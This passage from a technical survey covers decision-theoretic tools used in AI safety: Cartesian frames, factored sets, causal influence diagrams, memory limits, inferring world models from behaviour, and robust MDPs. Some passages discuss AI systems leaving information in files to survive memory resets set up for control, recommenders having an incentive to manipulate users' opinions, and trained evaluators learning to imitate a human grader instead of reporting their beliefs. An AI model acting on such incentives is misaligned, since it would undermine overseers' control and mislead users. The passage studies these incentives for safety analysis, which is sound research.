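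The same-choice rule depends on which actions count as the same in different situations, and a frame doesn't record this. For example, if we rename the worlds, a frame with only the rows "take it only in rain" and "take it only in sun" has the same matrix as one with only "take it" and "leave it". Garrabrant wanted a theory that treats both descriptions as equally basic. But a modeller who wants to impose an information limit has to do it before filling in the matrix, for example by generating the rows from an information field.

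Adding a row can also change what counts as observed in either direction.

| Rows in the frame | Can the agent observe rain? |
|---|---|
| Take it | Yes, trivially |
| Take it; leave it | No |
| Take it; leave it; take it only in rain | No |
| All four | Yes |

In the third case, the agent can already take the umbrella only in rain, which requires some information about the weather. It still doesn't count as observing rain, because it lacks the useless option of taking the umbrella only in sun. The definition is all-or-nothing, in that the agent must be able to pair every behaviour it can produce when S holds with every behaviour it can produce when S doesn't hold. Real agents often can't do this, because their memory is limited or some combinations of responses are too complicated for them.

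The result also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If the worlds record only the weather, the two rows for the person without a window become identical, and that person counts as observing rain. Leaving out detail can also hide an observation. Suppose one player is splitting $12 and offers a second player either $6 or $3. The second player sees the offer and accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If the worlds record only the payoffs, the world "nothing for either" appears in the columns for both offers, so no event can contain every world in one column and none in the other. The second player counts as observing nothing, although the frame includes all four ways of responding to the offers. If the worlds also record the offer, that player can observe it.

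### Two agents as a team

Frames can also describe teams. Let Alice have options A and face environments E, and let Bob have options B and face environments F. Each is part of the other's environment. The *tensor* of their frames describes both of them acting as one team, whose options are all the pairs (a, b). An environment for the team is a pair of functions: g turns Alice's option into an environment for Bob, and h turns Bob's option into an environment for Alice. Both must lead to the same world:

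a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for all a in A and b in B,

where ⋆ is the rule in Bob's frame.

Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to hold a party, and each world specifies who voted for it. Jack and Kate each have two options and face four environments, so there are 16 possible functions in each direction and 256 pairs of functions. Only two pairs satisfy the condition, one in which Luke votes for the party and one in which he votes against it.

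Now suppose the worlds record only whether the party takes place, which depends on a majority vote. If we form the tensor from these less detailed frames and ignore duplicates, it has six environments, two of which are the real ones. In the other four, respectively, the party always takes place, never takes place, depends only on Jack's vote, or depends only on Kate's. Jack and Kate can guarantee a party by both voting for it, but the tensor implies that they can't, because it includes an environment in which the party never takes place. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, the model includes behaviour by the other side that the rules don't allow, so it understates what the agents can guarantee.

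A tensor environment can respond to both members' options. If the options are simple acts, events can always unfold in some order, because the members act first and the environment then responds. But there may be no such order when the options are strategies that depend on signals, since each member's signal might depend on what the other does.

If there are two members and each can observe their own signal in the sense defined above, at least one can always go first. Suppose that, in some tensor environment, Alice's signal depended on Bob's option and Bob's signal depended on Alice's option. By the rule about columns, neither signal can depend on its receiver's own option. Let b₀ and b₁ be options for Bob that give Alice the signals 0 and 1, and let a₀ and a₁ be options for Alice that give Bob the signals 0 and 1. Because Alice can observe her signal, she has an option a* that matches a₀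 when the signal is 0 and a₁ when it is 1. If she uses a* and Bob chooses b₀, the world is the same as under a₀, so Bob's signal is 0. If Bob chooses b₁, the world is the same as under a₁, so his signal is 1. Bob's signal would then depend on his own option, which contradicts the rule about columns.

If Alice's frame lets her see Bob's action and Bob's frame lets him see hers, the tensor of the two frames has 16 options and no environments, so the contradiction appears as an empty matrix.

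The guarantee fails with three members, as the clapping-hands game shows. Each person has a frame whose rows are their four strategies and whose columns are the other two people's strategies. Each person can observe whether they hear a clap. The game is solvable, so its rules satisfy the conditions for an environment in the three-way tensor, but nobody can go first. The tensor therefore requires something like Witsenhausen's solvability but not causality, which the modeller has to check separately.

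### Observation in finite factored sets

Garrabrant (2021) later gave a different definition of observation in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. A *finite factored set* describes each possible situation by the values of several factors, and every combination of values corresponds to exactly one situation. Two features of the situation are *orthogonal* if they depend on no factor in common. Garrabrant proves that two features are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

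Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything about the world that the agent cares about. The agent observes E if

1. A is orthogonal to whether E holds
2. given that E does not hold, A is orthogonal to W.

In other words, the agent can't affect whether E holds, and if E doesn't hold, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. It can then safely choose as if E were true, though the definition doesn't imply that E is true.

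The umbrella carrier who can see out of a window affects the outcome in both rain and sun, so the modeller has to divide the choice into two parts. There are now eight combinations of three factors: the weather, what the person would do in rain, and what they would do in sun. The decision about rain has no effect if the sun shines, so that part of the agent observes rain. For the same reason, the other part observes sun. Garrabrant says that an agent observes which of several events holds if its choice divides into parts in this way.

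In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the first condition fails because the contents of the box depend on the person's choice. The second condition fails in *counterfactual mugging*, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

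The person's choice doesn't affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin had landed heads, being someone who pays would have earned them $10,000, so the second condition fails. By Garrabrant's definition, the person doesn't observe that the coin landed tails, even though they can see that it did.

A Cartesian frame gives the same verdict.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
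| Would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 |

To observe tails, the person would need a third row in which they receive $10,000 on heads and lose nothing on tails, but the predictor's rule excludes that row.

Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth ½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = $4,950 on average, while refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100. The definition identifies the assumption behind refusing, which is that a choice made after tails has no effect on what happens after heads. Someone who refuses may reply that the heads outcome can no longer occur, so effects on it don't matter. That is a disagreement about what a rational agent should care about, so a definition of observation can't determine which calculation to use.

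### Updateful and updateless observation

Philosophers and AI researchers call an agent *updateful* if it discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. An *updateless* agent keeps them and chooses the strategy that is best across all the possibilities. Cartesian frames can represent both kinds of agent.

On the updateful reading, the four-row umbrella frame combines two smaller agents. One is certain of rain and faces a single column, and the other is certain of sun. The environment determines which of them acts. Garrabrant shows that combining their frames gives the original matrix.

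On the updateless reading, the two smaller agents form a team in which each faces both rain and sun, but the rain agent's choice has no effect in sun and the sun agent's has no effect in rain. After we remove duplicate rows and columns, this gives the same matrix. In general, if there are finitely many possible observations, an agent can observe something under one reading exactly when it can under the other.

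The two readings differ when the agent only approximately satisfies the definition. In a version of counterfactual mugging with a prize of R dollars instead of $10,000, being willing to pay is worth ½R − 50 dollars on average, so an updateless agent pays only if R is more than 100. An updateful agent who sees tails refuses whatever the prize, because heads is no longer part of its problem. For prizes below $100, the two agents make the same choice, even though that choice still affects what happens on heads. The updateless reading is better suited to approximations because it lets us represent a small effect on the other possibilities and compare it with what is at stake now. Garrabrant suggests that an agent looking at a coin may assume for simplicity that its choice is independent of the other outcome, even if this is only roughly true.

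### Later work

By 2021 Garrabrant believed that factored sets captured time in a meaningful way and that Cartesian frames had mostly failed to. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. Factored sets make it easier to describe temporal order, but the main results about them so far require finite sets.

Cartesian frames do not include probabilities over environments. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work, which would let a frame express the idea that an agent maximises its expected payoff. Without them, the doctor's matrix can show which treatments she could give, but not that treatment c is best on average.

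*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to worlds with many agents by giving each agent its own set of options. It also adds a weaker form of control, where an agent can bring about an event with a given probability if the other agents behave in particular ways. This form of control is closer to how people talk about influence in a group, where hardly anyone can guarantee an outcome alone.

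*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference. It does not formally define such a frame, but speculates that the necessary building blocks already exist. Cartesian frames are a plausible candidate because they let the modeller draw the boundary around an agent in many places. But they provide no rule for choosing among those boundaries, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* identifies comparing such rules as an important direction for research.

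## Incentive analysis with influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph that shows what an agent can decide, what it knows when it decides, and what it is trying to achieve. Cartesian frames leave the boundary around the agent open, while an influence diagram fixes it at the start. In return, a modeller can often tell from the arrows alone which facts an optimal agent would benefit from learning and which parts of the world it would have a reason to influence. AI safety researchers use this to check, for example, whether a design rewards a system for manipulating its users. The answers depend on which arrows the modeller draws into each decision, including those that represent memory.

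### Variables, arrows and information links

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s. The diagrams contain chance variables, decisions and utilities, usually drawn as circles, squares and diamonds. An arrow into a chance variable or a utility shows what it depends on. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

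A policy gives the probability of each action for every combination of values of the variables with arrows into a decision. The same-choice rule is part of the diagram, because two situations belong to the same information set exactly when all of these variables have the same values in both. The arrows cannot form a loop, so there is always an order in which the decisions can happen.

In a *causal* influence diagram, the arrows between variables other than decisions represent causes, so setting a variable from outside can change only the variables downstream of it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws many proposed AI designs in this form. If an agent can see the state and knows how its environment works, each action needs only one incoming link, from the current state. For a partially observable Markov decision process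 (POMDP), the paper replaces the links from states to actions with links from present and past observations and past rewards.

### What an optimal agent would learn, respond to and influence

The *value of information* of a variable W for a decision D is the increase in the best achievable expected utility when the modeller adds a link from W to D. Someone who gets utility 1 for correctly naming the side a fair coin landed on can expect ½ without seeing the coin and 1 after seeing it, so seeing it is worth ½.

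In a diagram with one decision, D, the value of information of W is zero for all probabilities and payoffs if W is *d-separated* from the utilities downstream of D, given D and everything else the agent observes. If it is not d-separated, W has value for some probabilities and payoffs. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if we know the value of a variable on it where the arrows don't meet head to head, or if two arrows meet head to head at a variable and we know neither that variable nor anything downstream of it.

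Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, applies the test to a program that predicts university grades from an applicant's gender and high school. In this invented example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects nothing, so it is separated from the program's accuracy and has no value. The test does not show the high school to be useless, because the school carries information about education.

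A variable W has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in how W comes about would change the decision in at least one situation. To test for this, the modeller deletes every information link that the previous test shows to be useless and looks for a directed path from W to the decision. Race has such a path, through the high school, although race is not an input to the program. If the program loses access to the high school, the path disappears. Carey proves that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that it would treat some people differently if that attribute had been different. In other cases a response incentive is desirable, such as when the variable is a human's instruction.

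An *instrumental control incentive* concerns what the agent can gain by influencing a variable. Let W_d be the value W would have had if the agent had taken action d. The agent has this incentive on W, in a situation where it observes o, if for every optimal policy some action d gives

E[U with W replaced by W_d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

This comparison changes only W and keeps the agent's actual decision fixed, so the inequality isolates the part of the agent's success that depends on its influence over W. The graphical test checks for a directed path from the decision through W to a utility.

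Carey's example is a program that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change the opinions. To remove the path through opinions, the designers could instead reward the program for the clicks the user would have made if harmless posts had shaped their opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks, so the designers would have to estimate them. Posts that people like to click on for other reasons may also still change their minds as a side effect.

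For diagrams with one decision, Carey proves that all three tests are sound, meaning they never rule out an incentive that is present, and complete, meaning they rule out every incentive that can be ruled out from the arrows alone. A path that remains shows only that an incentive is possible, and the tests don't measure how strong it would be.

The result also depends on what the modeller treats as the agent. A Q-learner is a program that learns to estimate the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The program can have an incentive to control the next state if the modeller treats all of it as an agent that seeks reward, but if the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the next state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program behaves the same way in both cases, so the absence of a path in one diagram is weak evidence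 of safety until someone has justified that diagram.

### Several decisions and sufficient recall

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on its policy at the others. Carey describes a lock with the combination 9, 9. Someone who enters 9 first has a reason to control the second digit, but if they enter 8 first, they have already failed and the second digit doesn't matter. Carey therefore distinguishes an incentive that exists under every optimal policy from one that exists under at least one optimal policy.

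Perfect recall makes such problems easier to solve, but a weaker condition is enough. An agent has *sufficient recall* if anything it forgets is irrelevant to the decisions it still has to make. For example, a program that chooses a greeting based on a customer's language and later chooses a delivery route based on traffic can safely forget the language after choosing the greeting.

Fox and colleagues define sufficient recall exactly using a *mechanised graph*, which adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism of a chance variable is its probabilities, and the mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. An arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule if the best choice of that rule can depend on that mechanism. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision rules form no loop. The modeller can then find the best rules one at a time, starting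 with one that doesn't depend on the others.

Chris van Merwijk and colleagues proved in 2022 that a graphical test for value of information is complete for any diagram with sufficient recall, as Carey recounts. For response and control incentives, Carey shows that a modeller can treat all decisions except one as chance variables and apply the single-decision test. If the test rules out an incentive, no policy for the other decisions can create it, even without sufficient recall. However, a path that remains may not correspond to an incentive under optimal policies.

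### A coin, a note and a forgetful agent

Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip at its first decision and can write "heads" or "tails" on a note. At its second decision, it must name the result, and it receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| What the agent can use at the second decision | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ |
| Its memory of the coin | 1 |
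| The note | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Without recall, an agent that can read the note does best by using it to encode the true face. It can write the true face and later repeat what it reads, or write the opposite face and later reverse it. Under either optimal policy, changing the note to show the other face would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the note under every optimal policy.

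With recall, the agent can ignore the note and answer from memory. Changing the note then has no effect, so at least one optimal policy lacks the incentive. In the diagram, the note is separated from the payoff given the coin and the answer, so the modeller can delete the link from the note to the second decision. This leaves no path from the first decision through the note to the payoff. Without recall, that link is the agent's only source of information, so it has to stay.

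An agent that remembers the coin could still write the true face and copy it later, which also yields 1, and under this policy the note matters. So recall removes the incentive if the definition requires it to be present under every optimal policy, but not if one optimal policy is enough.

If writing on the note reduces the payoff by c and leaving it blank does not, agents with and without recall behave differently. An agent with recall never writes, while an agent without it can use a blank note to mean tails and write only when the coin shows heads. This strategy yields an expected payoff of 1 − c/2, which is better than guessing whenever c is less than 1.

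The version without recall also lacks sufficient recall, because the best way to write the note and the best way to read it depend on each other. Van Merwijk's theorem therefore doesn't cover the case in which the note matters most. Carey proves that information can have value in a further class of diagrams without sufficient recall, but nobody has yet found a complete test for all diagrams that lack it.

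Developers who clear a system's memory between sessions to make it easier to control can give the system a reason to leave information in files, messages or anything else that survives the reset. A safety analysis that assumes perfect recall could miss this incentive.

### Several agents with imperfect memories

A *multi-agent influence diagram* gives each agent its own decisions and utilities. Fox and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that offers a passenger, Alice, a discount depending on whether it has met a quota of journeys. Alice sees the price but not the quota. The taxi's best rule depends on how Alice responds to prices, but her best response to a price doesn't depend on how the taxi set it. The arrows between the two agents' decision rules therefore form no loop. Fox and colleagues call this property *sufficient information* and show that it guarantees a Nash equilibrium in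 which no agent randomises. If each agent has only sufficient recall, an equilibrium in behavioural policies still exists.

Without sufficient recall, there may be no such equilibrium. Fox and colleagues distinguish two ways memory can fail. A *forgetful* agent doesn't remember an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. An *absent-minded* agent, like the driver on the highway, can't tell whether it has already made a decision.

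The ordinary diagram can be identical for a forgetful agent and an absent-minded one, since both lack a link from the earlier decision to the later one. In the mechanised graph, a forgetful agent has a separate decision-rule node for each decision, so it can plan to act differently at each, but an absent-minded agent has one decision-rule node with arrows to both decisions. Each arrow stands for an independent random draw from the same rule.

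Their two examples are versions of matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the first version, Bob submits a move in advance, forgets it, and loses if he later makes a different move. This is the same problem the penalty taker faces, and it has no equilibrium in behavioural policies for the same reason.

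In the second version, Bob's coin starts with heads up and he may turn it over. If he leaves it, he sees heads again, can't remember whether he has already decided, and decides once more. If he turns the coin on this second occasion, he loses 2. Let r be the probability that he turns it whenever he sees heads. He ends with tails with probability r, with heads with probability (1 − r)², and with the penalty with probability r(1 − r). If Bob wins when the coins differ, his average payoff is

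- r² + r − 1 if Alice shows heads
- 3r² − 5r + 1 if Alice shows tails.

The best he can guarantee is about −0.47, with r near 0.38. If Alice shows each face half the time, his expected payoff is −2r(1 − r), which he can raise to 0 by always turning the coin or never turning it. But if he does either, Alice can beat him every time. The most he can guarantee is less than the lowest payoff Alice can hold him to, so this game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies either.

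Both games have an equilibrium in mixed policies, as does every finite multi-agent diagram. In the second game, Bob tosses a coin before play and then either always turns his penny or always leaves it, so the average payoff is 0 whatever Alice does. This adds a variable to the diagram for the result of the toss, with information links to both of Bob's decisions, and the modeller has to justify those extra links.

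Another repair lets a trusted mediator coordinate several agents. The mediator draws a complete set of policies at random and recommends one to each agent. The result is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. Fox and colleagues also define a version in which the mediator gives each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision, and show that the timing can matter a great deal.

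In their example, Alice applies to Bob for a job. She is equally likely to be hardworking or lazy, and Bob can't tell which. Hiring a hardworking Alice is worth 10 to him, hiring a lazy one is worth 0, and hiring nobody is worth 6. Alice gains 4 from the job if she is hardworking and 6 if she is lazy. She can send Bob one of two signals, neither of which directly reduces her payoff. If the mediator gives complete recommendations at the start, Bob never hires her in any correlated equilibrium.

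If the mediator waits until Alice knows her type, it can tell a hardworking Alice which signal serves as the password and give a lazy Alice a random signal. Bob hires whoever sends the password. A lazy Alice sends it half the time, so two thirds of the applicants who send it are hardworking, and hiring an applicant who sends it is worth 6⅔ to Bob on average. Alice's average payoff rises from 0 to 3.5 and Bob's from 6 to 6.5. The arrangement would fail if a lazy Alice learned the password.

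These problems are computationally hard because it is hard both to calculate probabilities in a large diagram and to search through the possible policies. Deciding whether an agent can beat a target payoff against fixed opponents involves both difficulties and is NP^PP-complete. If the diagram is close to a tree, the probabilities become tractable to calculate and the problem becomes NP-complete. Checking whether given policies form an equilibrium is similarly hard. Deciding whether any equilibrium in behavioural policies exists is NEXP-hard, like the general planning problem for teams. A computer can find the mediator's step-by-step version of an equilibrium in polynomial time if the diagram is close to a tree and the agents have sufficient recall.

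Such memory limits are common in reinforcement learning, where developers often train agents whose actions depend only on the current state. These agents use the same rule at every step, so they are absent-minded in this sense. Fox and colleagues note that games with no fixed end may have no equilibrium among such policies.

### Whether a link means that information is available or used

In the formal definitions, an information link from a variable to a decision means that the agent has access to that variable. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the variables linked to a decision *observable* and all others *latent*. For example, astronomers could at first only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846, he in effect added a link from it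 to his decisions.

An agent may receive information without being able to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera images and laser measurements to a human operator. The drone's AI also receives the laser data, so the diagram has a link from the data to each of them. But the operator can't interpret the data, and the AI may know far more about the shapes and distances of nearby objects.

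A modeller could instead draw a link only if the trained system uses the information. Everitt and colleagues' criterion for causal arrows would work here. It allows a directed path from X to Y only if an outside change to X could affect Y. A tester can change one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the system's action changes. This can prove that the system uses an input, but it can't easily prove that the system doesn't, since the system might respond to the input in a situation nobody tried.

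For a perfectly optimal agent with one decision, the choice makes little difference. Everitt and colleagues leave out links that an optimal policy doesn't need, but note that including them would be equally fair. The choice matters for trained systems, and neither reading is always the cautious one. If a link shows what is available, the diagram covers abilities that the system might acquire with more training, but it can also hide an incentive. Suppose the forgetful agent can read a long record that contains the coin's result, but usually fails to find the result there. A diagram based on access has a link from the coin to the second decision, so the agent appears not to need the note.

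A better model adds a variable for what the agent gets from the record. Suppose the agent finds the coin's result with probability q and otherwise finds nothing. Without a note, its best expected payoff is (1 + q)/2. If writing a note lowers the payoff by c, the agent can get 1 − c/2 with a note, so it should write whenever c is less than 1 − q. Even an agent that finds the result nine times in ten has a reason to write notes when c is less than 0.1. The same approach suits the drone's operator, whose decisions should depend on what the operator can infer from the laser data rather than on the data themselves.

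### What behaviour reveals about an agent's world model

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the diagram of the real environment from the diagram of the agent's beliefs about it. The second diagram is hard to observe directly, so researchers have asked how much of it they can infer from the agent's behavior.

A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will make a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to track what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this intuition into a theorem, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*. The researcher changes the environment's mechanisms one at a time or hides some of the agent's observations, tells the agent what has changed, and records its new policy. If the agent's policy is always optimal, then for almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, its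 choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If the policy is only close to optimal, its choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small.

The proof recovers the agent's probabilities from the points at which its decision changes. For example, the doctor can give treatment a, worth 10 in condition A and −10 in condition B, or treatment c, worth 6 in both. Let p be her probability for A. We tell her that we will cause condition A with probability α and otherwise not intervene, so A has probability α + (1 − α)p. Treatment a becomes better than c when this probability exceeds 0.8. If she switches to a at α = 0.6, then p = ½, and if she switches at α = 0.7, then p = ⅓. Repeating this with other interventions yields the other probabilities.

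The calculation works only because we know the doctor's payoffs. The same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, so we can't recover both without further assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its utility, though Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since extended the result to decisions that do. The theorem doesn't show how the agent stores its model, or that anything inside the agent resembles a causal graph.

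Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals, each a sequence of steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act at random and can't see the state. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. We let the agent begin with one action and succeed if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or begin with another and succeed if it opens more than k times. The agent's first action reveals which result it should consider more likely. If its choice switches near k = 35, the door opens about 35% of the time. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pushes, provided the agent's chance of success is always more than half the best possible.

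This can work even when all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the required events have happened, and it may succeed without ever being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness could also make the result false. So a system's success under limited observation is evidence of a detailed world model only if its tasks depend on the hidden details.

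All these theorems assume that the researcher can watch the agent under a wide range of interventions or goals. Someone who has watched it in only one environment knows much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of each on its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that puts their blood pressure in the healthy range.

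Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the existing data equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The models differ in what the drug does for patients who would otherwise have had unhealthy blood pressure, and the existing data contain no such cases. An observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. The data do limit the second treatment's advantage in the AI's model to between −40 and 80 percentage points. Observations from more environments can narrow such a range enough to rule out some actions. But if the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, no past behaviour can rule out any action.

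The same work considers what an AI believes about the fairness and harm of its decisions. An observer can't infer from the AI's behaviour whether it expects that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group, because the data are always consistent with there being no difference. Beliefs about harm are easier to limit. If a treatment works for 70% of patients, at most 30% can be people whom it did not cure but the usual treatment would have.

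Friedl and colleagues reach a negative result about goals. If developers train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers, the AI might learn to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer is always right during training, both policies earn full marks. Their answers differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The developers can't directly reward the AI for reporting its beliefs, because the true state of such code is latent for them and the diagram can have no arrow from it to the reward.

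They prove that if the evaluator can make mistakes outside the training situations, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, then every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator. The theorem applies to methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by examining what happens inside the system.

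## What the environment is allowed to know

A developer who can't predict which environment an AI system will meet can still look for a guarantee that holds in every possible one. For a fixed policy, that guarantee is the least the policy earns in any of these environments. Researchers describe this worst-case analysis as a game against the environment, which they often call nature or the adversary. The environment's "choices" are only a way of finding the minimum, so it needs no hostile intentions. But it does have strategies in this game, and the modeller has to decide what those strategies can depend on.

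### Guessing a hidden bit

Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, twice. It earns 1 for each correct guess and learns the result each time. The environment sets the bit knowing the agent's policy, including the probabilities of any random choices but not how they will turn out.

If the environment fixes the bit once for both rounds, the agent can guess at random, learn the bit from the result and guess correctly in the second round. This guarantees an expected total of ½ + 1 = 1.5. No policy guarantees more, because the environment could pick the bit by tossing a coin. Any first guess would then be right half the time, and the second can't earn more than 1.

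If the environment can choose the bit again before each guess, the first result gives no information about the second bit. Guessing at random both times scores 1 on average, and no policy can average more than 1 against an environment that tosses a new coin each round. If the environment's choice can depend on the guess, it can always pick the other bit, so the value is 0.

| Agent's policy | Bit fixed once | Bit chosen afresh before each guess | Bit chosen after each guess |
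|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, then repeat the bit just revealed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guess at random both times | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess 0, then 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best guarantee | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The best policy against a fixed bit does worse than blind guessing when the bit can change, because its second guess is predictable. The policy in the third row never randomises, so an environment that knows the policy can predict both guesses, much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

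The gaps grow with the number of rounds. Over n rounds the three best guarantees are n − ½, n/2 and 0.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a POMDP in which the agent sees the state. A *robust* MDP replaces the known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π, min over κ, of E[Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)],

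where κ is the environment's strategy, r is the payoff, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later payoffs.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, classify environments by what their transition probabilities can depend on, besides the agent's current action:

- a *history-dependent* environment can use everything that has happened so far
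- a *Markov* environment can use only the current state and the time
- a *time-homogeneous* environment can use only the current state, so it behaves the same way at every visit.

They classify agents in the same way.

*Rectangularity* describes which of the environment's choices are independent. Under *(s,a)-rectangularity*, the environment chooses separately for each state-action pair. Under *s-rectangularity*, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in information. An (s,a)-rectangular environment in effect sees the agent's action before choosing, while an s-rectangular one sees only the state and must decide in advance how to respond to each action.

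*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If the environment must pick a single p, an agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability reaches the good state half the time. If the environment may pick a different p for each action, it can make both lead to the bad state every time.

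Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock each day. Letting the worst-case demand depend on how much the shop has in stock is natural. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, demand can also depend on today's order, so it is low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. A policy that guards against such demand will be too cautious for most real shops.

Modellers accept this because rectangularity lets them calculate the worst case one state at a time. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, the two rectangular forms are the only ones that allow this. Restricting the environment further gives less pessimistic values but makes the problem harder to solve, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes.

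### When the robust Bellman equation holds

The state-by-state calculation uses the *robust Bellman equation*:

u(s) = max over φ, min over p in P(s), of E[r(s, a) + γ · u(s′)].

Here φ gives the agent's action probabilities, P(s) is the set of options the environment has in state s, and s′ is the next state. For the hidden bit, without discounting, the equation gives ½ for the last guess and so a total of 1 for both guesses. That is correct if the bit can change between rounds, but the true value is 1.5 if it can't. The equation takes a new minimum at each visit to a state, so it lets the environment change its choice even when the modeller meant that choice to be permanent, which is strategy fusion on the environment's side.

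Wang and colleagues worked out when the equation gives the right value. They combined the three kinds of agent with the three kinds of environment under four sets of conditions, for a total of 36 cases. In the table, a *convex* environment is one that can also use any probabilistic mixture of its options.

| Environment | Agent | Cases where the equation holds | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
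| (s,a)-rectangular | May or may not randomise | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, convex | May randomise | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, not convex | May randomise | 7 of 9 | The environment uses only the state, and the agent also uses time or history |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | May not randomise | 6 of 9 | The agent can use more of the past, or the time, than the environment can |

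The equation always holds if the environment can use at least as much information about time and history as the agent can. It can fail if the agent can use more, because the agent may then learn how the environment behaves and exploit its inability to adapt.

Their main counterexample resembles the hidden bit. From a starting state, one action leads to a payoff of 1 and the other to a payoff of −1, and the agent then returns to the start. The environment chooses once which action is good. The equation gives a value of 0, but an agent can guarantee itself γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.84 when γ is 0.9, by trying an action at random, then repeating it if it was good or switching if it was bad.

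An agent can gain even without learning anything. In another of their examples, the agent can't remember what happened but does know the time. It follows a fixed schedule, taking one action at first, then the other, and choosing at random after that. This guarantees at least 1.2, although the equation gives 1, because the environment must stick to one behaviour and neither of its two options is a good response to the whole schedule. Likewise, in the third row of the hidden-bit table, "guess 0, then 1" is right exactly once against a fixed bit.

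If the uncertainty set is convex, an agent that can randomise gains no advantage from learning. The environment could generate each bit with a fresh toss of a fair coin. It would then behave the same way in every round, but the agent could infer nothing about the second bit from the first, so the value would fall to 1. This differs from tossing a coin once and keeping the result, just as a behavioural strategy differs from a mixed one. A modeller who makes the set convex for mathematical convenience may therefore remove the agent's reason to learn. If the real uncertainty is whether two wires are crossed, the convex set would also include a machine whose wires are crossed at random half the time, even though no actual machine works that way.

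What the environment can do also depends on how the modeller defines the states. In problems with a fixed number of steps, modellers often use a separate copy of each state for each step, so "guessing in round 1" and "guessing in round 2" are different states. This makes no difference in an ordinary MDP, but in a robust MDP it lets even a time-homogeneous environment change the bit between rounds.

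### What an agent can gain by learning

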